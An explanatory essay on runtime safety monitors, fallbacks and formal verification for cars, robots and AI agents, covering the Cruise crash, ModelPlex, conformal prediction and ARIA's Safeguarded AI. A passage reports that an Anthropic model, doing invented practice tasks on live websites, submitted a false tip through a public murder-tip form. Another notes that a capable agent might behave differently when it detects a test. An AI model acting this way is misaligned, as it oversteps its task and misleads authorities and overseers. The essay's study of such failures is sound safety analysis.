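In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then responded to the collision by trying to pull over to the side of the road, which dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) underneath it and made her injuries worse. She survived with serious injuries.

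According to Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a light side impact, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash, but in this case a person was under the car and the only safe response was to stay still.

The safety proof for the Simplex architecture assumes that the backup is safe from every state in which it takes over. In the Cruise crash, the backup would have been safe in the state the software inferred, but it was dangerous in the actual state. The harm involved a variable missing from the model, since the software was not tracking the woman after the impact. A wider safety margin before the crash would not have corrected that. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary after a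 similar collision.

A common rule of thumb is that a machine should carry out its fallback when uncertain. The San Francisco crash shows why designers have to test the fallback as carefully as the alarm, including when it starts from states that the main system has misjudged.

### Practice tasks on live websites

Testers of software agents can also make a wrong assumption about the environment in which an agent acts. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The webpages were live, and the model submitted a false tip through one that let the public send information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

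Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. The test environment matters for monitor design because a made-up entry is harmless on a practice form and harmful on a police form, but the two forms can look the same on screen. A monitor that predicted only the next page might correctly predict a confirmation message in both cases.

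Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the assumption true, just as locking a company's servers does before an engineer applies a saved plan. But an agent that has practised only on copies may still meet something on the live web that the copies left out.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Arranged tests, such as the emergency-braking trials on closed tracks, measure failure rates only in situations that testers choose. Accidents reveal failures in other situations, but a rate estimated from a single accident is very uncertain. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a test of one million miles would have only a 1–10% chance of including such a collision, so a clean record over that distance would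 have provided almost no evidence about this failure.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can give better estimates of risk. After the Washington collision, the NTSB examined radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 on aeroplanes and on helicopters using two routes near the airport. It found 4,067 encounters in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within 1,000 ft of each other, and 348 within 500 ft. These figures show that the danger was routine, which the collision alone could not have shown. They don't give the collision-avoidance system's failure rate, because in many of the encounters the pilots may have seen each other and deliberately kept apart.

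People can also hide a pattern when they decide which events count. An FAA program automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 as possible safety risks. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. That was the wrong test for a route where aircraft could pass 75 ft apart without breaking any rule.

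A monitor's log can omit the same events that the monitor misses. Ground receivers recorded about 15 TCAS avoidance commands a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. But TCAS gives no commands to a descending aircraft below 900 ft, so this count leaves out every encounter in which both aircraft were as low as the two that collided. Radar data has no such cut-off, and the FAA already had it before the accident but had not used it to track close encounters.

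## Checking whether the model still fits the world

The simplified models in the earlier examples failed when a road was wetter, a driver less attentive or a web page newer than assumed. A designer can keep such a model and have the machine repeatedly check, as it runs, whether the model's assumptions still hold. Some software agents do a simple version of this by rechecking a page just before clicking. AETHER does too, by flagging rendered images that are no longer good enough to trust.

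### Turning a proof into a test

A safety proof covers a real machine only to the extent that the model behind it is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how a computer can check this while the machine runs. An engineer starts with a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe, and software derives from it a formula about two consecutive sensor readings. If the formula is true, the model could have produced the change between the readings, so the proof covers that change. If it is false, the proof no longer applies, and a fallback controller takes over.

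The main example is a water tank. A controller sets the flow at least once every ε seconds, and the model's water level changes by exactly the flow multiplied by the time. The tank can't overflow in the model if the inflow is never more than the remaining room divided by ε. The derived formula checks that the flow was within its limits, that the new level equals the old level plus flow times time, and that no more than ε seconds have passed. For a real tank, the second check needs some tolerance because no tank matches the model exactly.

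ModelPlex produces three monitors from one model. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. A model monitor then checks the measured result against the model. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would stay safe until the next cycle even if the tank deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. The switching logic in a Simplex architecture works much like the controller monitor, but it doesn't check whether the model of the machine is accurate.

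Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a reading every two seconds. After four seconds the controller chose an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor replaced it before it took effect. After 12 seconds an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 per second began. The controller monitor could not detect the inflow because the commands were still correct. The model monitor detected it at the next reading, when the tank held 0.1 more than it should have. The controller had already reduced the flow, so the tank still had room. At the highest flow the model allowed, the level would have reached 1.1 before the first alarm.

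The checks usually take little computation. For a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, the controller monitors needed only 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Model monitors can be much larger, with 1,111 operations for the cruise control and 19,850 for the speed-limit system. The paper offers the least evidence on prediction monitors, which matter most when the model is wrong, because it includes one only for the tank.

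### Weak brakes on a wet road

Suppose a car's safety proof assumes that full braking slows it at 6 to 8 m/s². The car brakes fully at 15 m/s, and a sensor measures its speed every tenth of a second. At the first reading, the speed should be between 14.2 and 14.4 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the speed would be 14.6 m/s, which is inconsistent with the model.

But each speed reading may be wrong by, say, 0.1 m/s. The difference between two readings may then be wrong by 0.2 m/s, and the first reading could still come from a car braking at 6 m/s². After 0.2 seconds, the car should have lost at least 1.2 m/s but has lost only 0.8 m/s. Sensor error of at most 0.2 m/s can't explain a gap of 0.4 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm.

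The table assumes that the readings are exact and that the car started braking 20 m from an obstacle. That distance passed the safety check because the car needs only 18.75 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

| Real braking | First alarm after braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | none | stops in time |
| 5.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | hits at 8 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 0.3 s | hits at 18 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 0.2 s | hits at 29 km/h |
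| 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | hits at 43 km/h |

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive tests that allow for sensor errors and disturbances such as wheel slip. These allowances prevent false alarms but delay detection of small mismatches.

### Why the alarm can come too late

In every table row with an alarm, the alarm is correct but the car still crashes, because the fallback is to brake fully and the car is already doing that. The monitor could not have warned earlier from these readings, since gentle braking looks the same whether the road allows a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² or 8 m/s². The car could have driven on the wet road for an hour without testing the model's assumption about how hard it can brake.

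Mitsch and Platzer distinguish bad commands from unexpected physical effects. A monitor can discard a bad command before the motors receive it, but it can measure a physical effect only after the effect has begun. They contrast this with ordinary software, which can often stop and report an error when a rule is broken. An agent that has just sent a payment is much like a car in this respect, because stopping and reporting an error doesn't by itself undo the payment.

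Another driver can cause the same problem. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a cruise control that must stay more than 10 m behind the car ahead. The monitor can delay or block the controller's commands and add its own between them. In the paper's example, the car ahead holds a constant 50 km/h and the following car can change its speed by at most 3 m/s². Under those assumptions, two cars 15 m apart at the same speed satisfy the rule indefinitely. But if the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the cars collide at about 9 km/h, even if the monitor detects the braking immediately and the following car brakes at 3 m/s² from the same instant.

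Detecting a mismatch is much more useful when the machine can do more than its model assumes. In the earlier motorway example, the rear car could still avoid a collision by braking slightly harder than the car-following rule assumed. Strauss and Mitsch use ModelPlex to derive monitors for that rule. A monitor that detected unexpectedly hard braking ahead could make the rear car brake harder too.

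A prediction monitor avoids the late alarm by allowing for the mismatch in advance, but the designer has to specify how large the mismatch could be. If the designer specifies that braking may fall to 4 m/s², the monitor requires the longer wet-road distance, which the designer should have used from the start. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real machine can differ from the model without limit.

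The model monitor is still worth having. After its first alarm, the car can assume weaker brakes for the rest of the journey, and frequent alarms show engineers that they need a better model.

### Margins set from past errors

Where no physical law limits the mismatch, a designer can estimate it from data. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of prediction errors into a safety margin:

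1. Collect *n* recordings that nobody used to train the predictor.
2. For each recording, measure the largest prediction error over the horizon.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the recordings, its error has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. This holds for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can verify, though a poor predictor will have a wider margin.

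The guarantee is an average over encounters, so it can leave out the people in danger. Suppose a constant-velocity forecast is off by 0.2 m for 97 of 99 recorded pedestrians and by 4 m for the two who turn into the road. The 95% margin is 0.2 m, which covers everyone except those two. The 99% margin is 4 m, which covers them too, but a robot that keeps an extra 4 m from every pedestrian will freeze on a busy pavement. A 99.9% guarantee would need at least 999 recordings.

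The method also assumes that the new encounter resembles the recorded ones, and the machine's own behaviour can break that assumption. Suppose engineers record people near a robot that stops whenever anyone comes within 3 m, calculate a margin of half a metre, and then let the robot pass people at that distance. People start to sidestep or hurry, the forecasts become less accurate, and the 95% guarantee no longer applies. The engineers can make new recordings, but if these change the margin, the robot's behaviour will change again, and people's behaviour may too.

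Some versions of the method allow for such changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2024) widens the margin to cover any shift in the data up to a stated size. The designer must then know how far people's behaviour could shift, which is much like having to know how weak the brakes could be.

### Monitors that overestimate risk

Another way to handle limited data is to make the monitor pessimistic wherever data is sparse. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* with hidden Markov models, which describe a system moving at random between states that the monitor can't observe directly. In one simulated scenario, an aircraft is landing while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor estimates the chance of a collision from uncertain vehicle positions.

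An ordinary model of this kind stores a single probability for each possible move. Skurka and colleagues store a range, and their monitor reports the highest risk those ranges allow. Suppose the range for a vehicle entering the runway starts at 1–99% and is given the weight of two observations. If a vehicle enters once in ten observations, their update rule narrows the range to about 8.5–25%. After ten entries in 100 observations, the range is 9.8–11.7%. The software then runs more simulations of situations where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart.

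Each monitor was compared with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities and makes the best use of the same observations. In almost all the small and medium-sized tests, the cautious monitor missed fewer failures than the ideal one at every alarm threshold, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. In a scenario with two robots, an ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half the runs, while the cautious one almost never did. Caution helped most in a test with rarely visited states, where the ordinary model sometimes rated a very dangerous situation as low-risk because it had so little data.

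The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the team withheld some variables from the learner. The cautious monitor then underestimated some risks, though fewer than the ordinary model did. Wider ranges can't make up for a state the model doesn't contain. The method also scaled poorly. On the largest landing scenarios, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the computation for a scenario with 21,520 states did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

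The proof that the monitor is cautious requires every true probability to lie inside its range. With unlimited data, the learning method converges on the true probabilities, but with limited data they may fall outside the ranges. Ten entries in 100 observations are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%, a much wider range than the 9.8–11.7% in the example. The monitor probably stayed cautious in the tests because it takes the worst value from many ranges at once.

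Skurka and colleagues also report that their monitors were much more accurate than one based on conformal prediction. This is weak evidence against conformal margins in general, because that monitor was designed for systems that don't move at random. The cautious monitor was slower, and in one test it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.6 for the conformal one.

### Errors shared by the planner and the monitor

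None of these methods helps much if the monitor receives the same wrong information as the planner. If their shared camera doesn't detect a pedestrian, the car's measured motion fits the model until the impact. A conformal margin can't cover the pedestrian either, because there is no forecast of the pedestrian's motion to put a margin around.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes this risk in learned world models. Some systems use one network both to predict the future and to choose or score actions, and the shared data and internal representation can cause a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several components together. In the survey's example, a robot's internal state loses the position of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. A safety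 filter that relied on the same internal state would approve the path too.

Even a partial overlap between a planner's errors and its monitor's can remove most of the benefit of a second check. If a planner misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a monitor misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the planner's misses come from a camera fault that also blinds the monitor, both miss about once in 2,000 encounters, or 50 times as often.

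How much the two systems can safely share depends on where the information is lost. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, only the planner's compressed description omitted the block, so a separate image encoder solved most of the problem without a second camera. Detecting a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the image requires another sensor, and detecting a mast missing from a shared map requires a method that doesn't rely on the map.

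The second system has to be good as well as independent. In the Harbin tests, predictions from other models helped the Qwen agent less than its own did.

### A model that reports its own gaps

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a world model should signal to the safety filter when its predictions lack evidence. Before each action, the system would check whether its observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether data support its risk estimates, and whether the backup is feasible. The filter would then accept, change or reject the action under its own rules.

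Suppose a car is waiting to turn left and a parked van blocks its view of the crossing. The crossing is most likely empty, so an ordinary world model might predict a safe turn. Under the proposal, the model's output would also include the possibility of a pedestrian behind the van. The car could then wait, or creep forward until the crossing is visible. This is better than treating every hidden space as occupied, because the car can act to get the missing information.

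The proposal is still a conceptual framework, and it works best for gaps that the model can represent. A car can calculate which part of a crossing it can't see, but it would have much more trouble reporting a hazard that its designers and training data never included. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better-calibrated probabilities can't reveal such a hazard. A report based on the planner's internal state could also share the planner's errors, so some of these checks probably need separate sensors or software.

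### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for checking actions against a model. It proposes three components for certifying even very capable, general-purpose AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification in that world model. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

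The argument for this approach is that a certificate covers every situation in the model, whereas testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a general agent may meet. A capable agent might also behave differently when it detects a test. A certificate can be easy to check even if it was hard to find. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the grid stays stable may be infeasible, but an AI system could search for a function similar to a barrier function, and a small trusted program could check that the function has the required properties.

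Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof establishes facts about a model, not about the world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model. For example, proving that an agent's laboratory instructions could never lead to a dangerous disease would require a model of human biology and of what people might do with the results. The effects of an agent that only sends emails are almost as hard to model, because they depend on how the recipients respond.

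Ammann, who is one of the 2024 paper's authors, describes several ways to reduce the problem:

- The model can include uncertainty to which nobody can assign exact probabilities, so it doesn't have to predict everything precisely.
- The specification can limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is easier than promising that no harm will happen.
- Engineers can start with narrower tasks such as balancing an energy grid, managing a supply chain or designing a clinical trial.
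- A run-time monitor can check whether new observations are consistent with the model.

These replies are good for machines with known physical limits but less convincing for agents that deal with people. If the model allows for every possible response to an email, some of those responses will be harmful, and the verifier may have to reject every email. Fraichard's robot had the same problem when the region people could reach filled its workspace. If the model leaves out the unlikely responses, the certificate doesn't cover them. A run-time monitor could detect one, but by then the agent can't unsend the email.

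Better AI will probably help more with the proofs than with this modelling problem. Ammann expects people's trust to depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proof work, and wants tools that help people audit both. An AI system could propose a more detailed model of how people behave, but someone would still have to show that the model leaves out nothing important.

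### Where ARIA's programme stands

The largest attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

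The programme has since moved away from that goal and cancelled the part that would have developed a general-purpose process for certifying AI systems. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leader said he would probably have selected no team for its machine-learning phase, because he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

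Ammann also writes in the programme's May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity funding as still open.

ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress and weaker prospects for international agreement, so it is not evidence that the technical approach failed. But the change leaves the central claim about general agents untested. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can verify a program's actual code, which leaves a smaller gap between the model and the real system. Success there would be good evidence that AI can produce useful proofs on a large scale, but weak evidence that anyone can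 model how people will respond to an agent.
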